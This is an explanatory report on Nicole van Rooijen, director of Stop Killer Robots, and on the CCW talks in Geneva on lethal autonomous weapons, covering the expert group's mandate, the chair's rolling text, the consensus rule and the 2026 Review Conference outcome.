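# Nicole van Rooijen and Stop Killer Robots at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

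## The Geneva talks, the expert group's mandate and van Rooijen's role

Nicole van Rooijen is the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and van Rooijen has spoken for the coalition about the talks since early 2025. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In November 2026 the convention's 128 member countries failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and settled for more talks until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

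### The convention and its protocols

The CCW is a framework treaty that states adopted in 1980 and that came into force in 1983. Its main text covers how countries join, when they meet and how they add to it. Separate agreements called protocols set the rules on particular weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and unexploded or abandoned ordnance.

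A country that joins must accept at least two of the five protocols and may add others later. Each protocol binds only the countries that have consented to it, and a new one takes effect six months after the twentieth country consents to it. These rules are in the treaty text that the International Committee of the Red Cross published as *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). The United States, for example, joined in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in January 2009, according to the treaty register, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

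A protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or the United States unless they accepted it. But either country can stop the CCW from adopting one, because CCW states decide by consensus, meaning that no state party formally objects.

Any state party may propose a new protocol at any time, and states have added two since 1980. The first, in 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. The second, in November 2003, covered explosive remnants of war and followed two years of work by government experts. The 2003 protocol is the hopeful precedent for the talks on autonomous weapons, though the experts in those talks have now been working for nine years.

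### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

States first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. They review the CCW roughly every five years, and in December 2016 its Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The "experts" are states' delegates, and any state party may take part. The group's first meeting, in November 2017, was the fourth CCW meeting on the subject, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reminded delegates. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed that international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, applies to these weapons.

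The talks stalled in December 2021, when governments at the Sixth Review Conference could not agree to begin negotiating new rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. In November 2023, CCW states gave the expert group the mandate under which it worked until September 2026. The core of the mandate is one long sentence in which almost every phrase is a compromise. States repeated that sentence in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

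The group's mandate was to "further consider and formulate". This went beyond discussion because formulating calls for written text, and the chair produced a draft known as the rolling text. But the mandate stopped short of negotiating, which in diplomatic usage means settling the terms of an agreement that states intend to adopt. Delegations took the difference seriously. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" at the November 2026 Review Conference, and that Russia refused the word "negotiate" to the end.

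The group was to do this "by consensus". The requirement applied to both the text and the report containing it, so an objection to either could stop the group.

The expert group was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument", not the instrument itself. An instrument is any agreed international text, binding or not. Its elements are the things it might contain, such as a definition, a list of prohibitions or a rule on accountability.

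Finally, the group was to work "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the eventual instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. This is probably why everyone accepted the mandate. States that wanted a treaty could point to "the example of existing Protocols" in the same sentence, while opponents of new law could point to "other possible measures".

The chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read the mandate narrowly. Opening the last session on 31 August 2026, he recited the task and added, "Nothing less, but also nothing more." He also promised not to ask delegations to "overperform on the mandate". Both remarks are in the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

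### Why finished elements would not start treaty negotiations

A hypothetical rule might require that a commander be able to switch off an autonomous weapon after launching it. If every delegation in the expert group agreed to this rule and the group included it in its report, it would become one element in the set, but nobody would be obliged to follow it.

States might next copy the report's sentence about the off switch into a political declaration or a protocol. A declaration would not be binding, so a government that built a weapon with no off switch would be breaking a promise but not the law. Under a protocol, a government that had consented to it would be violating international law. To get a protocol, CCW states would first have to agree on a mandate to negotiate, which is a decision that someone should draft one, preferably by a set date.

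The expert group could not give itself such a mandate. It could only report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where states would need a new consensus to start negotiations. The conference did not have to use the group's text either. The coalition noted early, in the unsigned Stop Killer Robots report *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), that states had no duty to adopt the final version of the draft.

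So finishing the elements was not strictly necessary either. States could have opened negotiations on an incomplete text, and Stop Killer Robots urged them to, calling the common ground already reached a good enough starting point. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a little over half of the 128, which might have been enough under majority voting.

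### The timetable and the 2026 target

The mandate gave the group ten days a year, which it used in two five-day sessions each year from 2024 to 2026. The last two sessions ran from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and the Review Conference followed from 16 to 20 November.

The group's mandate was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2024, which 161 states supported, urged states to meet that date, but they did not.

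The better-known date, the end of 2026, came from outside the CCW. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by then. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) recounts that delegates were still citing the appeal two years later. The expert group's mandate never included this target, though people often mention the two together. The two schedules were also hard to reconcile, since diplomats would have had less than six weeks to write a treaty if the Review Conference had launched negotiations on its closing day, 20 November 2026.

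The CCW route could have met the target only if the group had finished early and states had moved to negotiations around the end of 2025. Instead, CCW states nearly failed to find a chair for their annual meeting that November. In September, three regional groups had reported that they had no candidate. Uganda's deputy permanent representative in Geneva eventually took the post, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and include no general debate.

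In den Bosch conceded to Le Poidevin in March 2026 that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's deadline, which in any case lay outside the remit of his talks. He said even non-binding elements were proving hard to agree on (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

### Stop Killer Robots and its director

The coalition told the expert group in 2017 that it was founded in October 2012, but later gave the year as 2013 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It grew from over 250 organisations in August 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) to over 270 in more than 70 countries by May 2025.

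The coalition's aim has changed more than its recent statements suggest. The 2017 statement described the goal as "preemptively banning fully autonomous weapons". The coalition now asks for a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some systems, including autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest so that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. By this it means that people must understand the weapon, limit what it does and decide whether to use force. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) told states that the Review Conference must mandate negotiations on a legal instrument.

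Van Rooijen came to the campaign from the ICRC, where she worked for more than 15 years on protecting civilians in armed conflict. *Nicole van Rooijen*, a speaker biography from ICCR, lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan before she moved to Geneva. She holds master's degrees in international politics and human geography. The ICRC also wants a treaty, and the campaign openly aligns itself with the ICRC's position on anti-personnel systems.

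Van Rooijen became director of Stop Killer Robots in January 2025, the second year of the expert group's mandate. By then, states had set the group's task, held two of its six sessions and begun work on the chair's draft.

### What an observer may do in the room

Stop Killer Robots attends CCW meetings as an observer. By long-standing practice, observers may sit in the room and speak, but they have no part in decisions and can neither block a consensus nor help form one. States dispute what Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure allows observers to do. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Austria has argued that its clear intention is for observers to participate actively.

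Russia reads it more strictly. On 31 August 2026 its delegate agreed to confirm the rules for the expert group's last session, but said the agreement would lapse if non-governmental bodies "politicised" the work or accused state parties of anything. The group would then have to take up the rules again. Taken literally, this meant that one critical remark from a campaigner could have taken up part of the session's thirty hours. Before the Review Conference Russia went further and demanded a single slot for observers at the end of the day. Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* that Russia's main target was the European Union, also an observer. The dispute led Russia to block the agenda on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

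Observers also miss some of the drafting. In November 2024 the chair discussed his text with state parties alone, and in June 2026 he held two rounds of consultations with the states and a separate one with observers.

These limits may help explain why van Rooijen's 2025 statement to the expert group is technical and names no government, while her statement to the press in November 2026 singled out the United States, Israel and Russia.

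### Her statements on the talks

Colleagues have delivered many of the coalition's speeches in Geneva, often on one numbered "box", or section, of the chair's draft. Elizabeth Minor gave Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), Lauren Barnard gave Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) and Jennifer Menninger gave Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). Van Rooijen's own main statements are these:

- Undated, on taking up the post: an interview for the coalition's website, Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, in which she said: "We need States to start negotiations as soon as possible."
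- 4 March 2025, Geneva: a statement to the expert group on anti-personnel systems, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) published under her name.
- 12 May 2025, New York: a speech at informal UN consultations, Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report* (2025). Most of it condenses 29 submissions by other organisations. She listed the need for a binding treaty among the principles common to them, which goes further than her own account of the industry submissions, where she mentioned support for clearer standards. At the end she endorsed the Secretary-General's 2026 target.
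- 2025, after the New York meeting: an interview with a global alliance of civil society groups, CIVICUS's *‘Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable’*.
- 16 November 2026, the Review Conference's opening day: a statement to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. She said that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favoured a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed one, and she called for time-limited negotiations.
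- 21 November 2026, hours after the conference ended: a press release, which Løvold quotes, in which she said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

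## The chair's rolling text and what the coalition wanted in it

Most of the coalition's requests in Geneva concerned the rolling text. Robert in den Bosch put forward the first version at the expert group's second session of 2024. He told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026 that he had compiled it from states' proposals at the first session and from the group's earlier work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

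Delegations commented on the text box by box, and the chair revised it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, partial updates on 5 and 6 March 2025, a full update on 12 May, and two new drafts of Box I on consecutive days that September. In June 2026 the chair dropped the boxes, and in July he moved the text into the group's draft final report.

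The version of 18 December 2025 opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen a paragraph that nobody had challenged for a year. Because a single state could block the whole report, deleting a disputed phrase was often easier than keeping it.

### The five boxes in December 2025

Box I of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) set the scope by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" set of weapons and technology. The system had to be able to identify a target, select it and attack it, all "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". A weapon stays within the scope even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user means only to injure people or destroy objects. States could still change the wording later or exclude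 certain types of system.

In November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on "identify and/or select", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The December wording required both, and campaigners worried that a government might argue that its weapon fell outside the scope because a person had identified the target. The chair added the line about target parameters to address this concern, but a few observers found it inadequate, Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

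Box II restated existing law, including the point that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines".

Box III contained the prohibitions. States could not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are impossible to use lawfully for some other reason. They also could not use an autonomous weapon whose effects they were unable to anticipate and limit as the law requires, or direct one at civilians. They could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that nobody could use lawfully, except for a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Human Rights Watch objected that these paragraphs largely repeated existing humanitarian law, which is fair, since an indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether or not it is autonomous.

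The newer material came in the second half of the box, where "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was "needed" for compliance with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that included these:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations";
- making sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
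- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Box IV covered the weapon's whole life and again used "should". States would review each system's legality before deployment and again after any modification with a "significant impact" on targeting. They would test each system, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators. They would also try to reduce bias in the data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

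Box V, on accountability, was firmer in places. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states "must ensure individual accountability" through a human chain of command. It also required states to suppress violations and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. Understandable controls, guidance and training remained recommendations.

### Human control and a drone that searches for hours

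The coalition's own standard is "meaningful human control". In many cases it would probably lead to the same result as the phrase in Box III, but the two differ on a loitering drone, which circles until it finds something to attack. Officers might, for example, send one to search ten square kilometres for six hours and strike any armoured vehicle it recognises.

Under the December text, the people launching the drone have already done much of what Box III recommends by limiting the area, time and type of target. They do not need a radio link, since a self-destruct mechanism would do instead. The remaining question is whether they can "adequately" anticipate the drone's effects in the sixth hour. They probably can in an empty desert, but may not be able to on a road that refugees might start using at noon. The term "context-appropriate" leaves that assessment largely to the army that launches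 the drone.

The coalition's standard has similar requirements, so it might accept the drone over the desert too, depending partly on the software. Lauren Barnard, speaking for Stop Killer Robots on 4 March 2026, warned that realistic simulations can indicate how only simpler, deterministic systems will behave. The coalition believes many more complex systems could never be under meaningful human control. If the drone used complex software of this kind to recognise vehicles, the coalition could reject it however small the search area, while the December text would allow it after suitable testing and review.

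The two standards also differ in how they treat systems that lack human control. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, explains that the coalition wants a treaty to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The rolling text had no such prohibition. In its comments on the December version, Human Rights Watch was willing to accept either term if the prohibition was added.

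Some governments wanted an even looser human role. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record on the last day of the September 2026 session that the wording did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, one decision at launch could cover all six hours. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia said that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves.

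### Van Rooijen's argument against anti-personnel weapons

On 4 March 2025 van Rooijen asked the expert group to add an explicit prohibition on targeting people to Box III. In her statement for Stop Killer Robots, she supported the request with two claims about what software can recognise and one about morality.

She began with the difficulty of telling combatants from civilians. Tanks, munitions and military facilities are comparatively easy to identify, but there is "no stable and universal 'combatant' target profile". A human has to judge from context whether someone is a combatant, and she concluded that nobody can build software that makes the distinction accurately.

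A defender of these weapons could reply that a soldier also has only sights, sounds and some background knowledge to go on, and that software with the same information might one day do as well. The law also requires only a profile that works where the weapon is used, which might be a stretch of trenches that civilians left months ago. So "impossible" seems too strong, especially as a forecast about software, but her point about context still holds. A crude profile such as "anyone in this zone" is only as good as the commander's knowledge of who is there, which becomes more out of date the longer the weapon searches.

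Van Rooijen then said that software has trouble recognising people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they are injured or surrendering), so the risk of unlawful killing is high. She said friendly troops nearby would also be in danger.

The view that existing law suffices is strongest here. The law already forbids attacks on the wounded and on those who surrender, so a commander may not send a weapon that would kill them regardless. An artillery shell cannot recognise a white flag either, and no treaty bans artillery. This argument is weak because it leaves so much to the commander. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. If that is right, case-by-case judgement and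 an outright ban would lead to much the same result, and outsiders could check a ban more easily.

She argued on moral grounds that intentional killing needs a justification, and that humans must make the decision because no algorithm can recognise a human being as human or understand what it means to end a life. A remark by the UK's delegate on 31 August 2026, though made on a different point, could serve as an answer. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said, "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human." If the officer who launches the drone is the one who decides to kill, the drone, like a missile, does not have to justify anything.

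Van Rooijen's conclusion also requires the premise that the person deciding must have considered this particular target, or at least the target's situation. Many people find that convincing, but it is demanding, since gunners routinely fire at people they cannot see. The Holy See took her side on 31 August 2026, arguing that moral judgement involves conscience and "the recognition of the other as a person".

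The two claims about recognition weaken as software improves, but the moral claim would hold even for a weapon that never misidentified anyone. It is also the claim least likely to persuade a government that sees the question as purely legal. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. But the CCW's protocols exist because states thought general rules were not enough for certain weapons, which is an obvious difficulty for Russia's position. Humanitarian law also governs armed conflict, while the ICRC warns that police forces might acquire anti-personnel systems too, and human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary.

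### "Military objectives by nature"

The draft van Rooijen was addressing contained a partial substitute for the ban she wanted. It would have let autonomous weapons target only objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Soldiers are not objects, so the clause would have kept these weapons from targeting people, although it did not mention people. She welcomed the clause as an attempt to deal with the problem.

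Restricting targets to objects such as tanks and radars would also have excluded objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A drone that searches for hours could easily hit such a bus after the soldiers have left, and the restriction would largely prevent this.

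By December 2025 the clause had lost the words "by nature" and read "military objects", although the ICRC cites that paragraph as an instance of the older restriction. The draft report of July 2026 had no such limit. In August the ICRC proposed restoring the restriction and adding a ban on systems triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". On the opening day of the last session, Sri Lanka and the Holy See also asked for a ban on weapons that target people, but they did not get one.

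### The coalition's other drafting requests

Elizabeth Minor spoke about Box I for Stop Killer Robots on 1 September 2025. She asked states to keep the characterisation broad and leave any narrower definition for treaty negotiations. She also asked them to remove the word "lethal", since lethality is "an effect rather than a characteristic" of a weapon. A drone that blinds or maims would raise the same problem of control.

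Barnard asked states to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from Box IV because it implied that the measures that followed were not legally binding. She also wanted to remove "significant" from the paragraph on modifications because it would let a government decide that a software update was too small to review. She said that "algorithmic bias" would be a better term than "unintended bias", and that no one can eliminate such bias entirely, which was another reason to ban anti-personnel systems.

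Barnard's most consequential request was to restore a requirement that the chair had cut from an earlier draft by December 2025. It told states to make the effects of autonomous weapons adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for them. Barnard asked for it to go in either Box III or Box IV, and Human Rights Watch also asked for it in Box III.

Jennifer Menninger spoke on Box V for Stop Killer Robots the same day and asked for less. She welcomed the measures on interfaces and training, and argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it. She had one minor objection, to the phrase "human command and control", because she said chains of command "will and must always be human".

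The coalition won something from this round, because by July 2026 the draft again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In an unsigned August paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told states to make sure the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened".

### What states cut in September 2026

When the last session opened, Brazil, speaking for 39 state parties, and Algeria, speaking for the African states, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the United States had concerns, and two diplomats told Le Poidevin that it had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries for support on the text. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

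On Thursday 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph against making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Campaigners may have had mixed feelings, because the December version of the paragraph also contained the exception for training and countermeasures, which some observers had called a loophole.

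Switzerland described what was left as the minimum. Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". Delegates then took the paragraphs on human control into an informal meeting that evening, and in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, with the clock officially stopped on Friday, they adopted a report with further cuts. Human Rights Watch listed them:

- The references to design and development went. In December, states had to take the prohibitions into account at those stages as well as in use.
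- So did the reference to ethical considerations.
- The legal standard narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. In den Bosch later described it slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict".
- Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared for the second time.

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria said "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. So much of the bargaining was informal that it is hard to tell which government demanded which cut. On human judgement, the evidence points to Washington, which had sought flexibility there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. In the meeting room, the US delegate described the remaining work as technical, arguing that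 any legal principle in the text had to be accurate and that states belonged to different treaties. That is a reasonable concern about a term like "explainability", which some delegations did not accept as an agreed legal term, but it explains less well why a non-binding text had to lose its reference to ethics.

The phrase for the human role had also changed by the last session, when delegates were discussing "control and human judgment", apparently without "context-appropriate". The order matters because "human" describes only the judgement. The UK preferred this version, explaining that humans exercise judgement while states put "measures of control" in place. A geofence or a timer could count as such a measure. The African states wanted judgement to come before control and inform it.

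The adopted characterisation now defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as any set of weapons and components "operating together" that could pick out and attack a target, with no human operator intervening, "in a way that results in loss of life". The coalition had wanted lethality out of the definition, but states moved it into the main sentence. The practical loss may be small, because the chair put on record that a system's capability decides whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. The chair also recorded that the group had considered and rejected wording about purpose or primary function.

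In other respects the scope may even have grown. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the old phrase, "functionally integrated", covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside it, since the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser and might include sensors across a network, although the chair maintained that the meaning was the same.

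The chair's explanation also changes whether the loitering drone counts as an autonomous weapon. It does not count for a given attack if officers have identified a particular enemy formation and send the drone against it, but it does if they send it to find any armoured vehicle in the area, because the drone itself then selects targets within that category.

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said the group had fulfilled its mandate. Human Rights Watch found the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria said the report's ambition was "quite below our expectations" but also wanted to negotiate from it. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

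## The consensus rule and the states accused of blocking a treaty

Russia and the United States were able to weaken the September report because the expert group had to adopt it by consensus. The Review Conference worked under the same rule in November.

Under the consensus rule, the chair proposes a decision and asks for objections. If no state party objects, the decision stands without a vote. A government that dislikes the decision can stay silent and state its reservations afterwards, so consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote, in which every country has to say yes. It is much harder to reach than a majority, because one objection stops a decision that everyone else supports.

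On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained, and Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution passed because the Assembly decides by majority. Under consensus, which doesn't require every country to vote yes, the nine abstainers could have let it pass by not objecting, but any one of the five opponents could have blocked it.

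Many international bodies resort to a vote when a dispute drags on, particularly over procedure, but Løvold points out that the CCW does not have this option. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has gone "from an aspiration to a requirement". A state can therefore hold up all the work that follows by objecting to the agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggested that such tactics were one reason so few delegations wanted to chair the Review Conference.

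### The coalition's case against the rule

The coalition argues that most states want binding rules, that a single objection can block them under the CCW's consensus rule, and that the objectors are developing the weapons in question. By this argument, the CCW lets the governments that a treaty would restrain decide whether one is written. The coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made this case in December 2021, when the previous Review Conference failed. It accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, that were "already investing heavily" in autonomous weapons of using the rule to hold the majority "hostage".

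Van Rooijen made the first part of the argument in her statement of 16 November 2026, which contrasted a "vast majority" of states with about a dozen opponents. A month earlier she had said she wanted "nothing less than a time-bound negotiation mandate on a legally binding instrument" from the conference (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

Consensus gives every state party the same veto, but the veto is much more useful to states that oppose a treaty. Austria could block a weak mandate just as Russia could block a strong one, but either deadlock would leave the law as it is, so only the governments that want a treaty would lose. This is probably a better argument against the rule than the size of the majority.

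The point about motives is also reasonable. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc notes, a month before the United States opposed binding rules in Geneva. But a government with an interest in a weapon can still be right about the law.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists have used at least five figures for the majority. The lowest comes from a joint statement that Brazil read to the expert group in September 2025. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the coalition's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, describes the statement. A higher figure is in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference.

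| States | What they had done | When |
|---|---|---|
| 42, later 46 | Called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument | September and November 2025 |
| 76 | Supported moving to negotiations (70 of them were CCW parties) | September 2026 |
| 98 | Supported a binding protocol or were open to one | November 2026 |
| 130 | Appeared on the coalition's list of supporters of a binding instrument | November 2026 |
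| 163 | Voted at the UN for CCW negotiations on "an instrument" | October 2026 |

The numbers mostly rise as the commitment becomes looser. The 42 states endorsed a particular draft and said they were ready to negotiate from it in the CCW. The 130 have supported a binding instrument in principle, without necessarily agreeing on when or where to negotiate it. The 163 voted for a resolution that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so not all of them can be counted as supporters of a treaty.

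The headline's word "support" may overstate the figure of 98, because being open to a protocol is weaker than supporting one. Still, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also put support for binding rules at about 100 states. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three quarters of the 128.

Van Rooijen was speaking of states worldwide, so the list of 130 is the right one to compare with her claim. It covers roughly two thirds of the UN's 193 members. That is a clear majority, but "vast" is generous because about 50 countries are neither on the list nor among the dozen she describes as opponents.

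Her count of opponents is better supported. Five countries voted against the UN resolution in October. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States and Israel resisted binding rules in Geneva, as did the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. The last four did not vote against the resolution, presumably because it did not ask them to accept anything binding, but adding them to the five makes at least nine opponents.

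### Why the opponents reject new law

The United States set out its reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards summarises. It proposed that the expert group spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt voluntary rules sooner and update them as technology and military practice changed.

The first half of that argument is less convincing because Washington asked for five years when treaty supporters were asking for one or two. The second half is fair, since each state would have to consent individually to an amended protocol, while states could revise guidelines at an ordinary meeting.

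The United States also objected that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. Every CCW protocol does this, and the United States has itself chosen which ones to join.

The most substantial argument in the American paper was that nobody has established that the weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, and that states' experience with autonomous functions shows these can "reduce the risks to civilians". The United States concluded that it would be against the CCW's own purposes to "hamper responsible innovation". The argument is plausible for some systems. A missile that can distinguish a radar from the building next to it may well be safer than an unguided one. It is much less clear that this experience applies to weapons that target people, and a treaty on the coalition's two-tier model would ban only those weapons and regulate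 systems like the missile.

Better accuracy would not answer van Rooijen's moral objection. She told CIVICUS in 2025 that "enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable".

Russia says nobody has given convincing reasons for additional restrictions, a position close to the American one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, offers the simpler explanation that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons.

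### Whether consensus keeps the major powers involved

The usual defence of consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. A treaty that Russia, the United States and Israel had no part in writing would probably bind few of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. If those governments can block anything they dislike, they have less reason to walk out, and any agreement they accept should carry more weight.

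The CCW has achieved some results this way. It adopted its protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war with the major powers taking part. In September 2026, Russia and the United States did not block the expert group's report. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Robert in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the group had adopted it by consensus. Neither government can easily dismiss the report as the work of other countries, however weak the text is.

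A state can decline to join a protocol, so it does not need a veto to avoid being bound. The veto gives it control over what other states agree among themselves in the CCW. A government might want that control because a treaty could affect it even if it didn't join. Its allies might join and then refuse to take part in certain operations, and the public would have a standard by which to judge its weapons. The United States and Russia may consider avoiding this pressure a legitimate interest, while the coalition sees creating it as much of the purpose of a treaty.

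The defence also assumes that powers at the table will eventually agree to something useful. After nine years of work by the expert group, there is little evidence that they will agree on binding rules, though there is some that they can agree on shared language.

### Three proposals and a dispute over the agenda

States brought three main proposals for the next mandate to the Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol in 2028. The third was the American plan for five years and a non-binding text.

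The Peruvian plan allowed thirty days for negotiations, five more than the plan from the seven countries, but would have finished a year later. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline. In an unsigned appeal that Løvold quotes, it said that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

Russia raised the issue of observers before anyone could discuss these plans. Two annual meetings under existing CCW protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines, ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas because Russia insisted on its single slot for observers. It also wanted the whole slot to end if any state party complained that an observer had been political. Its delegate said that the European Union, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine, had "continued to abuse its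 status".

Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Løvold reports that the United States also objected to them, so it was not working with Russia on everything.

On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda over the same issue. Delegations got around this by meeting informally in private, without observers, according to Stanciuc. Russia had therefore kept out the European Union and campaigners such as van Rooijen, and made the bargaining harder for outsiders to follow.

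### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week a clear majority backed the Peruvian plan, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The most detailed account of what happened next is by Løvold, who gives this sequence:

- **Thursday evening:** Delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Instrument or instruments" had appeared as an alternative to "protocol", and states would develop new rules only "where necessary".
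- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night:** This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no presumption.
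- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so he is not a neutral source. On the Friday, he told Reuters that the draft looked "designed to keep talks trapped" in the consensus process. He presents every step that night as a concession to Russia and the United States, although the change from a framework protocol to a plain one looks more like a gain for the treaty's supporters.

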